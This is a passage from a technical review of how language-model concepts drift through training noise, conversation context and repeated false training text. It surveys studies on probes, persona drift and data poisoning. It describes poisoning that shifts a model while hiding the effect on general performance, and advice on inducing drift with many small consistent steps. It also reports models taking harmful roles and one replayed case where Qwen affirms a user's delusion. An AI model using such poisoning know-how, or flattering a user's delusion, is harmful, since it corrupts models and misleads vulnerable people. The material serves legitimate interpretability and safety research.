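Wilam measured how much the model relied on the carriers by setting their activations to zero and comparing the rise in loss with the rise from removing a random set of the same size. The median difference was 0.06 nats at 4 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end. An extra 0.40 nats of loss means the probability of the correct token falls by about a third. The confidence intervals for the last two figures (0.03–0.66 and 0.10–0.70) overlap almost completely, so the growth after 84 billion tokens is less certain than the growth since the first checkpoint.

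The carrier neurons kept changing. Only 14% of those listed at 84 billion tokens were still on the list by the end. Removing the neurons on the old list at that point raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing random neurons, a difference that could be chance. The function had moved to other neurons while the model's performance stayed level. The share of carriers that changed beyond the noise over 20,000 to 30,000 steps fell from 40% just after 84 billion tokens to 30% near the end. That was still about twice the noise, and the list did not settle for any of the 169 constructs.

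### Testing the null result

To check whether his method would have missed settling, Wilam edited the measured curves so that the change stopped at a known point in training, either abruptly or gradually, with noise taken from other constructs. He tried five points between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, with 338 trials of each kind at each point. His rule detected at least 99.1% of abrupt settlings at every point and at least 99.4% of gradual ones up to 500 billion tokens. It detected no gradual settling at 1 or 1.5 trillion tokens, because the curves were still levelling off when training ended. It raised no false alarms in 338 unedited curves.

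Abrupt settling within those dates is therefore very unlikely, and so is gradual settling in the first quarter of training. Gradual settling later remains possible.

Wilam's correction to the rule seems justified, although changing a rule after seeing the data is normally a reason for suspicion. Under the original rule, twelve constructs appeared to have settled, all at the same checkpoint near the end. This happened because late checkpoints have only close neighbours to compare with, and close neighbours always look more alike. Wilam had also predicted in writing that the carriers would settle, so the result went against his own hypothesis.

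### A stable pool with changing members

Neurons that left a list tended to come back. Wilam counted about 18 million departures between neighbouring checkpoints, and 57% of them ended in a return. Among comparison neurons that were off the list at the same time, only 17% joined it later. Half of the absences lasted no more than 10,000 steps. For most departures, the neuron's response fell by more than the noise, so small fluctuations around the 5% cutoff don't explain the returns. But no old list came back in full. Each construct seems to have a lasting pool of neurons that can represent it, and training keeps selecting a different sample from that pool.

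Free diffusion, as in Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network, fits only part of this. Wilam measured one layer and compared how far its weights moved with how far a free random walk with steps of size η would go. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the weights moved 65% of that distance early in training and 30% late in training, so something confined them, and more tightly as training went on. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov also found that representations of frequent inputs drift more slowly, but in OpenCoder the carriers of common constructs changed just as fast as those of rare ones.

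New learning might also push carriers out, since the model's overall training loss was still falling. The evidence for this is weak, because constructs' carriers changed only slightly more when other constructs' lists were growing (a correlation of 0.09). Wilam favors the explanation that noise moves the model among different ways of implementing the same function, within limits that tighten for unknown reasons. When the developers lowered the learning rate near the end, in a separate branch of training, the carriers of all 169 constructs changed more slowly. This would be expected if noise were the cause, but the mix of training data changed at the same time. Separating the effects of the learning rate and the data mix would take a second training run on the same data with a different learning-rate schedule.

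Probe results give only limited support for explaining all this drift as a change of encoding. Probes retrained at each of three checkpoints distinguished real uses of a construct from decoys with a median accuracy of 99.8–99.9%, so the information stayed readable. But the accuracy was already 99.8% at the first of those checkpoints, and Wilam notes that scores so close to 100% cannot rank constructs or checkpoints. He also reports no frozen probe, which would have tested whether the old coordinates still worked.

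Relations between constructs did change. For 11,402 of the 14,196 pairs, the two constructs shared fewer carriers at the end than at the start. But the overlap between the model's two tokens for "for", one for indented lines and one for unindented lines, rose from 44% to 59% of the maximum that noise allows. Wilam interprets this as a partial shift from representing the token toward representing its role. A pure rotation of the activations would preserve these relations, apart from any distortion caused by the neuron-by-neuron lists, so the change is most likely a reorganisation that the tested behaviour doesn't depend on. These results come from one training run and generated Python code.

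### When drift destroys a distinction

Loops appeared throughout OpenCoder's training data. If noise had damaged the model's ability to handle them, the loss would have risen and the next updates would have repaired the damage. But when the training data no longer uses a distinction, nothing repairs damage to it. Luo and colleagues created this situation by deleting three of six interchangeable forms from an artificial grammar. The model stopped producing the deleted forms long before it stopped understanding them.

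The grammar builds sequences of 16 tokens in four levels. At each level, a symbol expands into a pair of lower symbols, much as a sentence divides into a noun phrase and a verb phrase. To test whether a 12.6-million-parameter model still treated a deleted pair as a synonym, Luo and colleagues took a sequence x, replaced one permitted pair with a deleted synonym to get Rx, and compared the activations near the end of the two sequences:

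q = (1/d) · average of ĥ(x)·ĥ(Rx)

d is the number of entries in an activation, and ĥ is the activation after scaling each entry to have mean 0 and variance 1. If the swap makes no difference, q is 1. For example, with d = 2, an activation of (1, −1) gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1 if the swap leaves it unchanged, and (1 − 1)/2 = 0 if the swap changes it to (1, 1). They also computed q for swaps to a symbol with a different meaning. When the score for a deleted synonym falls toward the score for those swaps, the model has started to treat the synonym as if it had a different meaning.

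Output suppression proceeded one level at a time. With three forms kept, each higher level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below it. But the representations at the three probed levels began to deteriorate at about the same time, which suggests a general process rather than something learned from the data level by level.

At that late stage the model's behaviour failed too. When Luo and colleagues gave it the first half of a sequence to complete, it increasingly often wrote a second half that did not fit. This happened almost only when the first half contained deleted forms. The same items had changed both their neighbours and their effect on the output, which is good evidence that their meaning had changed, although no one had intended it.

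### Two processes with different timing

Luo and colleagues attribute the early suppression to a consistent push from the new data and the later loss to accumulated noise. They tested this by changing the learning rate, η. Their optimizer, Adam, moves each weight by about η per step, whatever the gradient's size. After t steps in the same direction, a weight has moved about η·t. If the direction is random at each step, most of the movement cancels out and the typical distance is only η·√t. Moving a distance D therefore takes about D/η steps with consistent pushes and (D/η)² steps with random ones.

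For a distance of 0.01, this gives:

| Learning rate | Steps with consistent pushes | Steps with random pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.00005 | 200 | 40,000 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Halving the learning rate η doubles the time consistent pushes take to produce a given change and quadruples the time random pushes take. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned at rates of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. The curves for output suppression lined up when they multiplied the number of steps by η, and the curves for q lined up when they multiplied it by η². The exponent for q is 2, rather than 3 as in Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network, because Adam fixes the size of each step.

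In a further test, Luo and colleagues removed the consistent push altogether by changing the loss to ignore any wrong token once its probability fell to about 1/3,000 of the most likely token's. Suppression then stopped at a low level, but q fell on the same schedule as before. Continued pressure against the deleted forms evidently did not cause their representations to erode.

By the same arithmetic, someone trying to induce drift should get cleaner results from many tiny steps in one direction than from fewer large ones. Suppose a researcher wants to move each weight by 0.01 with perfectly consistent pushes. At a learning rate of 0.0001 this takes 100 steps, during which random pushes of the same size would add up to about 0.001, or 10% of the intended movement. At 0.000001 it takes 10,000 steps, but the random pushes would add up to only about 0.0001, or 1%. Real pushes are never perfectly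 consistent, though repeated training on the same false statement may come fairly close.

### Speeding up the loss or preventing it

Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each step. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, this moves the weights substantially over about 1/(ηλ) steps, or 100,000 steps when η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, weight decay made the model lose its representations of the deleted forms sooner when this period was shorter than the time noise took to erase them. When the period was longer, weight decay made little difference because noise erased the representations first.

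They also tried pulling the weights toward their pretrained values θ₀ instead of toward zero:

θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ)

To track the representations, the researchers trained a probe on permitted forms and tested it on deleted ones, so it could succeed only if the model still represented both the same way. With a strong enough pull, the probe's accuracy stayed close to 100% throughout runs of up to 10 million steps. The weakest pull only delayed the drop in accuracy. Even the strongest pull barely affected the suppression of outputs, because suppressing outputs takes only a small change in the weights.

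Fine-tuning can therefore suppress a behaviour while preserving a representation. This is useful to anyone who wants to fine-tune a model without eroding what it knows, but it also means that a model that no longer shows an unwanted behaviour may still have the underlying ability.

Retraining on the full grammar gave similar results. Before the slow loss, the model recovered the deleted forms at the upper three levels faster than a new model learned them. After the loss, it did so only for the forms at the top level. These results come from a single run. Recovery was already slowing while the probe still worked, so slow recovery alone does not show that a representation has been lost.

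### How far the result extends

The bilingual version used a 34-million-parameter model trained on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French. To track its representation of French during English-only fine-tuning, Luo and colleagues compared its activations for normal French sentences with those for the same sentences in scrambled word order. When the representation deteriorated, the two sets of activations became much more alike, so the model was losing the distinction between coherent and scrambled French. At about the same point, relevant French context began to help less in predicting what came next. The results were similar for English and Turkish, which share much less grammar than English and French do.

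This supports the order of events, but the evidence that noise is the cause comes from the grammar, where Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate. They also fine-tuned larger models, versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on code in a single formatting style, and saw a similar separation only in limited cases.

Many practical training runs are also too short for much noise to accumulate. *Capsule Lens* (2026) tracked the directions for individual word concepts, such as "greeting" and "police", over 200 steps of reinforcement learning. In a late layer, the cosine distance from the original direction ended between 0.018 and 0.033, a rotation of about 11 to 15 degrees. By Tsatsos's cosine rule, a rotation of that size would reduce the separation between a frozen probe's classes by less than 4%. One can't tell from this result whether noise or the reward caused the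 rotation, so one can't use it to predict how far the directions would rotate over 20,000 steps.

### Features that become more abstract

Representations tend to change in a particular way during pretraining, whereas noise moves them in no consistent direction. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied this with crosscoders, which are like sparse autoencoders but are trained on several checkpoints at once, so that researchers can follow each feature (an entry in the crosscoder's dictionary) from one checkpoint to the next. They tested whether models of about a billion parameters from the Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM families made verbs agree with their subjects.

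For each feature, they estimated how much removing it at each checkpoint would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb. They then divided the size of each effect by the total across checkpoints:

share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / (sum of |effects| at all checkpoints)

In Pythia, a feature for the word fragment "-ans" became less important relative to its early role, with shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. A feature for nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance", became more important, with shares of 0.00, 0.18 and 0.82 at the same checkpoints. Accuracy had passed 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stayed stable. The last two checkpoints shared many of their most important features, but others appeared only after accuracy had levelled off.

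The multilingual model BLOOM began with separate features for some grammatical roles in different languages and developed more shared ones as training continued. Between 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, the overlap between languages in the top features for grammatical agreement grew, while accuracy hardly changed. It grew most among languages written in the Latin script. Much of Hindi's overlap with the other languages came from features for punctuation and brackets.

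If a model replaces a separate feature for each language with one that covers several, it groups together cases it used to keep apart. That would be a change of meaning, but it would add a generalisation rather than destroy a distinction. The evidence for any single feature is weak because Bayazit and colleagues labelled features by hand from the texts that activated them most, looked at one middle layer per model and estimated the effects from gradients. Korznikov and colleagues' results on artificial data are another reason not to trust individual dictionary entries. The overall trend is more believable because it appears in three families of models, and because Wilam, using a method without a dictionary, also found the two "for" tokens converging.

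A model's behaviour can thus stay stable while both noise and learning change its representations during training. An experiment on induced drift therefore needs a comparison model trained for the same number of steps, at the same learning rate, and on similar text, but without the intervention meant to shift the concept. If the comparison were an untouched copy of the original model, all of this ordinary drift would look like an effect of the intervention.

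## How a conversation can shift what a concept stands for

A model's representations also change without further training. The weights stay the same, but in each layer an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the same statement has different activations after different conversations.

In the toy example, a thousand small changes moved False A across the probe's boundary. The turns of a conversation could do the same, though the shift would not carry over to a new conversation. The effects of real turns don't simply add up, because attention takes a weighted average over earlier tokens and a new turn can reduce the weight on the old ones.

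### Answers that changed sides

Lampinen and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. They had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one to reverse the correct answer, and they removed ambiguous questions by hand. Because "yes" and "no" were correct equally often, a probe couldn't succeed just by telling the two words apart. Some questions were general, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

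The researchers supplied both answers to every question, one at a time, and read the activation at the answer. That way they could also see how the model represented an answer it would not have given. They summarised the readings as a margin:

margin = sum over questions q of [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ is the non-factual one. Suppose that for the question about sound, "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, so the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation lowers both scores by 4, the question still adds 5, because shifting both scores equally doesn't change the margin. If "No" instead drops to −1 and "Yes" rises to 2, the question adds −3, and the probe ranks the wrong answer above the right one.

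The first experiment used a game in which a user tells the model that it is opposite day and asks for reversed answers. Two examples follow, and in one the model places all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. By the end of these three turns, the margin for general questions had turned negative, and a direction for ethics flipped too.

A probe trained only in an empty context had probably learned, in part, to detect the answer the model is supposed to give, which in ordinary use is nearly always the factual one. This is a more likely explanation than a change in the model's beliefs about physics. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a stricter probe on data that also included opposite-day examples, labelled according to the real facts.

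The stricter probe also flipped, but only for questions on the conversation's topic. The researchers replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written: a published one about a model's consciousness, and an invented one in which the model explains the power of chakras (energy centres of the body in some spiritual traditions) and ends up describing itself as a god. In both, the margin for questions on the topic became negative, while the margin for general questions stayed roughly level.

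The model's own answers changed in much the same way. The table gives the share it got right.

| Questions | Empty context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The model got every question about chakras wrong, whereas a model that was merely confused about them would have got about half right. The fall in the identity row, from 90.0% to 63.3%, also suggests that the shift wasn't confined to chakras. That makes sense if the model is speaking as a god.

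People disagree about whether language models have experiences, so choosing the "factual" answer about consciousness is a labelling decision. The chakras conversation is therefore the cleaner case, although the model started from a lower baseline there.

### Playing a part and telling a story

The shift occurred whether or not the model had written its own side of the conversation. When Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma the user's half of the consciousness conversation live, with small changes to fit its replies, the readings flipped much as they had in the replay.

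The model's readings changed most when the context had it making unusual claims in its own voice. They hardly changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun that the model supplied at the user's request. A story about a conscious language model also named Gemma had somewhat more effect, but still much less than the conversations. Exposure to unusual claims therefore isn't enough to explain the larger changes.

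A scripted argument supports the same conclusion. Two copies of a language model debated whether they are conscious, one for and one against, and Gemma's readings swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. If the conversation had been slowly shifting the concept, we would expect the readings to move in one direction, or at least to settle somewhere in the middle.

Bigger models shifted more. Gemma 3 12B showed a weaker effect, and the 4B model showed almost none. Size itself could be the cause, or the smallest model may follow long conversations less well. Qwen3 14B's representation flipped in the opposite-day conversation, but Lampinen and colleagues could not test the model on the consciousness conversation because it got only 52.2% of those questions right to begin with.

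The researchers also tried to undo the shift by adding one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. In it, the user reveals that the model is being evaluated and asks it to review its replies, and the model criticises them. The margin for chakra questions moved a long way back toward the correct answers but did not become positive again. The margin for general questions unexpectedly fell, though the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly. The researchers suggest that criticising its own behaviour may have made the model less confident, but they did not test this.

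Steering also became unreliable. The researchers used the token just before the answer to find a direction that predicted "yes". Adding this direction in an empty context pushed the model toward "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same push moved answers on chakras toward "no", while in the consciousness conversation it kept its usual effect. Shafran and Geva's finding that the output is sensitive to different directions in different contexts could explain the reversal, but nobody has traced the mechanism here. Testing the push in an empty context, and even in one long conversation, would therefore not have shown that it would backfire in another.

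### Familiar words in a new arrangement

Factuality is a broad concept, and its direction may mix several things. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, studied the simpler case of relations between ordinary words. They placed words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid, then listed the words along a path from neighbour to neighbour. Llama 3.1 8B received only this list. To continue it correctly, the model had to name a neighbour of the last word.

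With a short list, the words' activations reflected their usual meanings. As the list grew, the average activations in later layers came to form the shape of the grid. The same happened with words arranged in a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, as they were in the ring.

To measure this, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

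E = sum over neighbouring pairs (i, j) of ‖h_i − h_j‖²

For three words in the order apple–car–bird, each represented by one number, the energy is the sum of the squared differences between neighbours. If apple is at 0, car at 3 and bird at 1, the energy is 3² + 2² = 13. If the context moves them to 0, 1 and 2, the energy falls to 1² + 1² = 2. A model could also bring the energy to zero by giving every word the same activation, so the researchers repeated the measurement on standardised activations and got similar but noisier results. In Llama, the energy reached its lowest point shortly before the predictions improved.

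The new arrangement partly controlled the output. Park and colleagues took the activation of the last word and changed its two main components to match those of another word. On the ring, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word 61% of the time, compared with 20% without the change. On the square grid, the figures were 57% and 17%. The two components therefore carry much, but not all, of the information the model uses.

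Days of the week are a harder case because they already have a strong order, the circle that earlier work found in Mistral and Llama. When Park and colleagues shuffled the seven days into a new ring, the old circle remained in the two largest components of the activations, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. At first the model continued the list in calendar order, but it soon stopped doing so, and with enough examples it followed the new order.

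So the context added a second set of relations and left the first in place. The drift doesn't appear in the main two components, though the predictions alone might suggest that the calendar relations were gone. By the definition used for the tomato, "Monday" has changed its meaning for the task of continuing this list. Predictions within the list can't show whether the model would also have answered "What day comes after Monday?" incorrectly.

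There is reason to think it would not. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) reproduced the grids in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B, then tested what else the models could do with them. The models reliably continued the list with a valid word when it was part of their own unfinished reply, but often failed when it was in the user's message, separated from the reply by a few formatting tokens. The grid in their activations was just as clear in the second case, perhaps slightly clearer.

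A second, slightly more demanding task added examples of a rule after the list, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it on the grid. Accuracy reached only about 40% even on the easiest grids. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt stated every word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The words' activations also reflected the grid less faithfully in the examples than in the list.

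Lepori and colleagues call such representations inert, meaning that a researcher can read them but the model does not use them for the task at hand. This seriously limits attempts to induce drift through context, because the context can rearrange concepts in the model's activations without affecting what the model does next.

### Opinions after debates and books

Researchers can't access the activations of commercial models, so they have to study the models' behavior instead. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task and then asked the question again. They also compared the models' actions before and after the task, mostly by having them choose among tools, where each choice implied a position.

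In the first set of tasks, another model argued with the tested one for ten rounds about moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns. In the second set, where the questions were about politics, the tested model either read up to 80,000 words by political and historical authors or did its own web research. The table shows how often two of the models changed position.

| Task | GPT-5, stated belief | GPT-5, action | Claude 4 Sonnet, stated belief | Claude 4 Sonnet, action |
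|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion with facts | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Web research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

Stated beliefs shifted within the first few rounds of persuasion and then levelled off, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Testing with opinion questions alone can therefore understate drift. In debate, for example, Claude's actions changed more often than its stated beliefs did.

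The debate figures probably overstate how easily models change their positions in general. For the safety questions, Geng and colleagues chose requests that one model accepted and another refused, and models may hold only weak positions on such borderline cases. Some changes may also be due to chance, since a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. But chance can't easily explain why reading tended to move models' stated beliefs toward the politics of the text.

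It is less clear what in the text causes the shift. Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most related to each survey question, and the shift did not consistently shrink. They conclude that the broader framing matters more than specific information. Grok 4's results after conservative texts fit this conclusion, with a shift of 90% both when no sentences were blanked out and when 200 were. But these tests used only three books from each political side and ten questions, and some results varied by 20 points or more as the number of blanked sentences changed.

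None of this shows whether a concept changed. A model that changes its answer on gun control may have weighed new arguments without changing its concept of liberty, or it may be agreeing with the last speaker.

The results of *Shadows in the Attention* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) are hard to use, although the study seems closer to the question because it measures activations and adds context in small steps. It added text to questions in 15 rounds after a baseline and reported that false answers and internal drift grew together until both levelled off. However, its detector already flagged 78–96% of answers after the first round, which leaves little room for growth. From round 7 on, the reported similarity between answers and reference answers is the same to four decimal places for all six models, and at two of those rounds two different models have identical values on all ten measures.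 Six models writing their own answers would be very unlikely to produce these matches, which suggests that the scored text included the added context or that there was an error in compiling the results.

The internal measurements also have problems. Wei and colleagues compared the model's attention over a short text with its attention over a longer one by filling the missing positions with near-zeros. This pushes the measure close to its maximum of 0.693 whatever the added text contains, and the models' values in any round differ by less than 0.003. The distance between final activations does not have this flaw, but it did not grow steadily. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it fell from 0.155 to 0.115 with relevant text and from 0.139 to 0.067 with irrelevant text. The study also had no neutral text of the same length for comparison. It therefore can't show that small additions of misleading text build up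 into drift, and its claim that errors become locked in beyond a threshold has little support.

### Drifting away from the assistant

A better-controlled measurement over many turns concerns the model's persona, the character it presents. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from engineer to ghost, and averaged the activations for each. They then took a difference of means:

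v = (average of h as the default assistant) − (average of h over the roles)

This direction is called the assistant axis. Pushing activations away from its assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally named the company that developed it. With its activations pushed this way, it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

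Lu and colleagues then simulated 100 conversations in each of four areas, with another model playing the user for up to 15 turns. Conversations about coding and writing stayed near the assistant end. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved well away from it, even though the simulated users were not trying to break the model's character. This happened in all three models and with each of the three models that played the user.

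The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and less on where the model was before. If so, much of what looks like slow drift in the model comes from the user's messages becoming more emotional or more philosophical.

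The effect of the earlier conversation is hard to separate from the effect of the current question, because what a user writes depends on what the model has just written. Lampinen and colleagues separated the two, at least for factuality, by putting the same question after different conversations. The factuality readings differed, so the earlier text must have had an effect of its own.

Models that moved further from their assistant persona were more likely to give harmful replies, but did not always do so. When a first turn assigned a role and a second made a harmful request, the model's distance from the assistant persona after the first turn correlated with harmful replies at 0.39–0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant persona, but the model complied more often when playing the demon.

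To keep models near the assistant end, Lu and colleagues used a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the dot product, v has length 1 and τ is the lowest value allowed. With v = (1, 0) and τ = 3, an activation of (1, 5) has a dot product of 1. The minimum of 1 − 3 and 0 is −2, so the activation becomes (3, 5). An activation of (4, 5) stays as it is. Unlike ordinary steering, capping does nothing unless the dot product falls below τ, which suits a method meant to run all the time.

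The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of a large sample of replies in and out of role, and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies to prompts that assign a dangerous persona fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. They chose these settings after trying many on the same tests, so the benefit would probably be smaller on new prompts.

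That figure also comes from single prompts, so it doesn't measure gradual drift. The evidence on gradual drift is a few replayed conversations. In one, a user becomes convinced that they have awakened Qwen, and it replies, "You're not losing touch with reality". With the cap on, Qwen answered the same messages more cautiously and did not encourage the delusion. Because the user's messages were fixed in advance, the replay can't show how a real user would have responded to those answers.

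### From a flipped direction to a changed concept

It is tempting to read Lampinen and colleagues' results as showing that a conversation can change a model's concept of truth. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. In an empty context, a direction separates factual answers from non-factual ones.
2. After the conversation, answers on the conversation's topic fall on the opposite sides.
3. The direction carries the model's concept of factuality in both contexts.
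4. If a concept now sorts the same answers differently, its meaning has changed.
5. Therefore, the conversation has changed the meaning of the model's concept of factuality.

The readings are solid for the larger Gemma models, though they come from a handful of conversations. They do not depend much on the exact layer, and they don't depend on training the probe with labels. Lampinen and colleagues tried a method that looks for a direction on which "yes" and "no" consistently receive opposite values, and its readings also flipped on topic questions. It was less reliable overall, and after a long conversation it often did worse than chance even on general facts.

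The assumption that the direction represents factuality in both contexts is much less certain. The opposite-day test showed that the first probe had learned something other than factuality, and retraining it ruled out only that one alternative. The stricter probe could still be tracking which answer fits the character the model is playing, except when a game has been announced.

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested how truth probes respond to preceding sentences. The probes' readings changed with context, even when that context should make no difference to whether a statement is true. But when the researchers moved a premise's activation along a probe's direction, the reading for a conclusion drawn from that premise also moved. The directions therefore seem to play some part in the model's reasoning, even if they don't represent truth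 alone.

Even a perfect probe would not establish that the concept had changed, because its reading can also change with the subject matter. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked a model how happy a story was after each sentence, and trained probes that could predict the ratings from activations. The happiness reading dropped when the hero fell into a hole and rose after he rescued the creatures trapped there. The story's changing mood explains these readings without any change in the model's concept of happiness.

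By the same reasoning, the chakras conversation may have changed the model's representation of chakras but not its representation of factuality. The steady readings on general questions support this, just as tomato moving while apple and pear stay put suggests a new belief about tomatoes. But the support is weak, because a character who believes in chakras can also accept that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum. The readings on those questions would stay the same even if "factual" had come to stand for "what this character holds true". A better test would use a character who rejects some basic science that the conversation never mentions.

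Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play interpretation, in which the model's representations fit the role it is currently playing and its knowledge has not changed. This accounts for the swings in the two-sided argument and the weak effect of stories. It also fits the finding that replayed and live conversations have similar effects, since either can give the model a role to play.

Role-play does not always have this effect. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They compared false claims the person would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, with others on the same topics that the person would have rejected. Given only a prompt describing the character, the model identified as that person in every test. The probe's scores favoured the claims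 the character believed for all 15 characters, but the researchers judge the overall change in the representation of truth to be small.

Playing a part reverses the readings in one study but only shifts them slightly in the other. The studies differ in several ways. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain statements rather than answers to questions, and put the statements in the user's turn. They report that scoring the statements in the model's own turn made no significant difference, so their placement is unlikely to explain the gap. Their prompts also described a character from the start, whereas the chakras conversation led up to one. The two probes may also measure different things, one closer to what the character would assert and the other closer to what the model would otherwise treat as true.

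Applying each probe to the other study's conversations would help to settle this. It would also help to compute the assistant axis for Gemma 3 and cap it during the chakras conversation. If the factuality readings then no longer flipped, that would be good evidence that the change of role had caused the flip.

On present evidence, a conversation can change how a model classifies particular claims, in both its activations and its answers, for as long as the model keeps playing the role. That meets the definition of a change of meaning for those claims in that context, but it falls well short of showing that the model has a new concept of factuality.

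### What remains when the context ends

A shift within a conversation counts as drift only if it lasts after the pressure stops, while the earlier text is still in the conversation, and there is little evidence on whether shifts do. In the experiments where the readings returned, new text had pushed them back. One round of self-criticism partly restored the chakra readings. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information and later asked it ordinary how-to questions, which moved its readings back into the assistant's usual range. Qwen then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns, after consistently complying with the earlier unethical requests.

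Deleting the conversation removes the shift, so inducing lasting drift through context alone requires keeping the text or supplying it again each time. Memory features can do this without anyone intending it, because they save notes from one session and insert them into the next. A saved note that the user and the model agreed on some strange claim could restore part of the role that went with it, although a summary may well have less effect than the full conversation. Geng and colleagues raise the concern that opinions could shift gradually across sessions in this way, but they measured beliefs only immediately after each task.

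## How repeated training on false statements replaces a learned fact

Training on false statements changes the weights, so its effects outlast any one conversation. When the statements all support the same false claim, they can produce directed drift, in which someone steers each step toward a chosen end. Each training step on a text that calls a hockey puck a "ball" slightly raises the probability of "ball" in similar contexts and lowers that of "puck". Later texts like it change the weights in nearly the same direction, so the changes add up.

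If the training data also contains the truth, the changes stop adding up at some point. Suppose a single weight w controls the answer. True texts have the loss ½w², so on their own they would settle w at 0. False texts have the loss ½(w − 1)² and would settle it at 1. When a share ε of the texts is false, training minimises

(1 − ε)·½w² + ε·½(w − 1)²

and w settles at ε. With 10% false texts, w ends at 0.1 and the loss on true texts rises by 0.005. With 20%, w ends at 0.2 and the loss rises by 0.02. Doubling the share doubles the shift and quadruples the rise in loss, but for small shares that rise is tiny.

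Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, prove a general version of this for smooth losses. (Poisoning means planting text in the training data to change the model.) For a small share ε of poisoned text, the weights shift by approximately

θ_ε − θ₀ = −ε H⁻¹ g

Here θ₀ is the setting of the weights that clean text alone would produce, H describes how sharply the loss on clean text curves around that setting, and g is the gradient on poisoned text minus the gradient on clean text. So in theory, a small share of poisoned text can move a model in a fixed direction while its general performance hardly changes. In Halder and colleagues' pretraining runs, however, performance on clean text worsened as a non-integer power of that share, not as the square the theory predicts, so at least one of the theory's assumptions fails. The runs also used gibberish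 and translated text as the poison, which may not affect a model the way false facts do.

### A changed fact or a changed concept

A model that learns that hockey players hit a ball has changed one fact. Its concepts of pucks and balls have changed only if it also treats other cases differently, for example by describing balls in general as flat.

*Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) makes this distinction testable by treating a concept as a name plus a definition and keeping its instances separate. For example, "publisher" is a name, "company that prints and distributes pressed goods or electronic media" is its definition, and Victoria University Press is an instance. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) used this approach to test ROME, a method that rewrites a chosen association directly in the weights. After an edit changed the definition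 the model gave for a concept, the model still tended to classify the old instances as members. Repeated training on text might change more than a direct edit does, but a new answer to one question isn't enough to show that it has.

### Raising the share of false text

*Layer of Truth* is the most direct study of repeated false text. It continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The study collected 212 items of well-established knowledge but trained on only 52 of them to save money. Each item had a true answer and a plausible false one, such as "puck" and "ball", "zebra" and "okapi", or "Paris" and "Marseille". In separate runs of nearly 12,000 steps, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the texts gave the false answer.

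With four texts per step, a run covers about 47,000 texts, or roughly 900 per item. At the lowest ratio, each item gets about 90 false texts and 810 true ones.

The researchers measured which answer a model preferred by comparing log-likelihoods:

ΔLL = LL(correct) − LL(incorrect)

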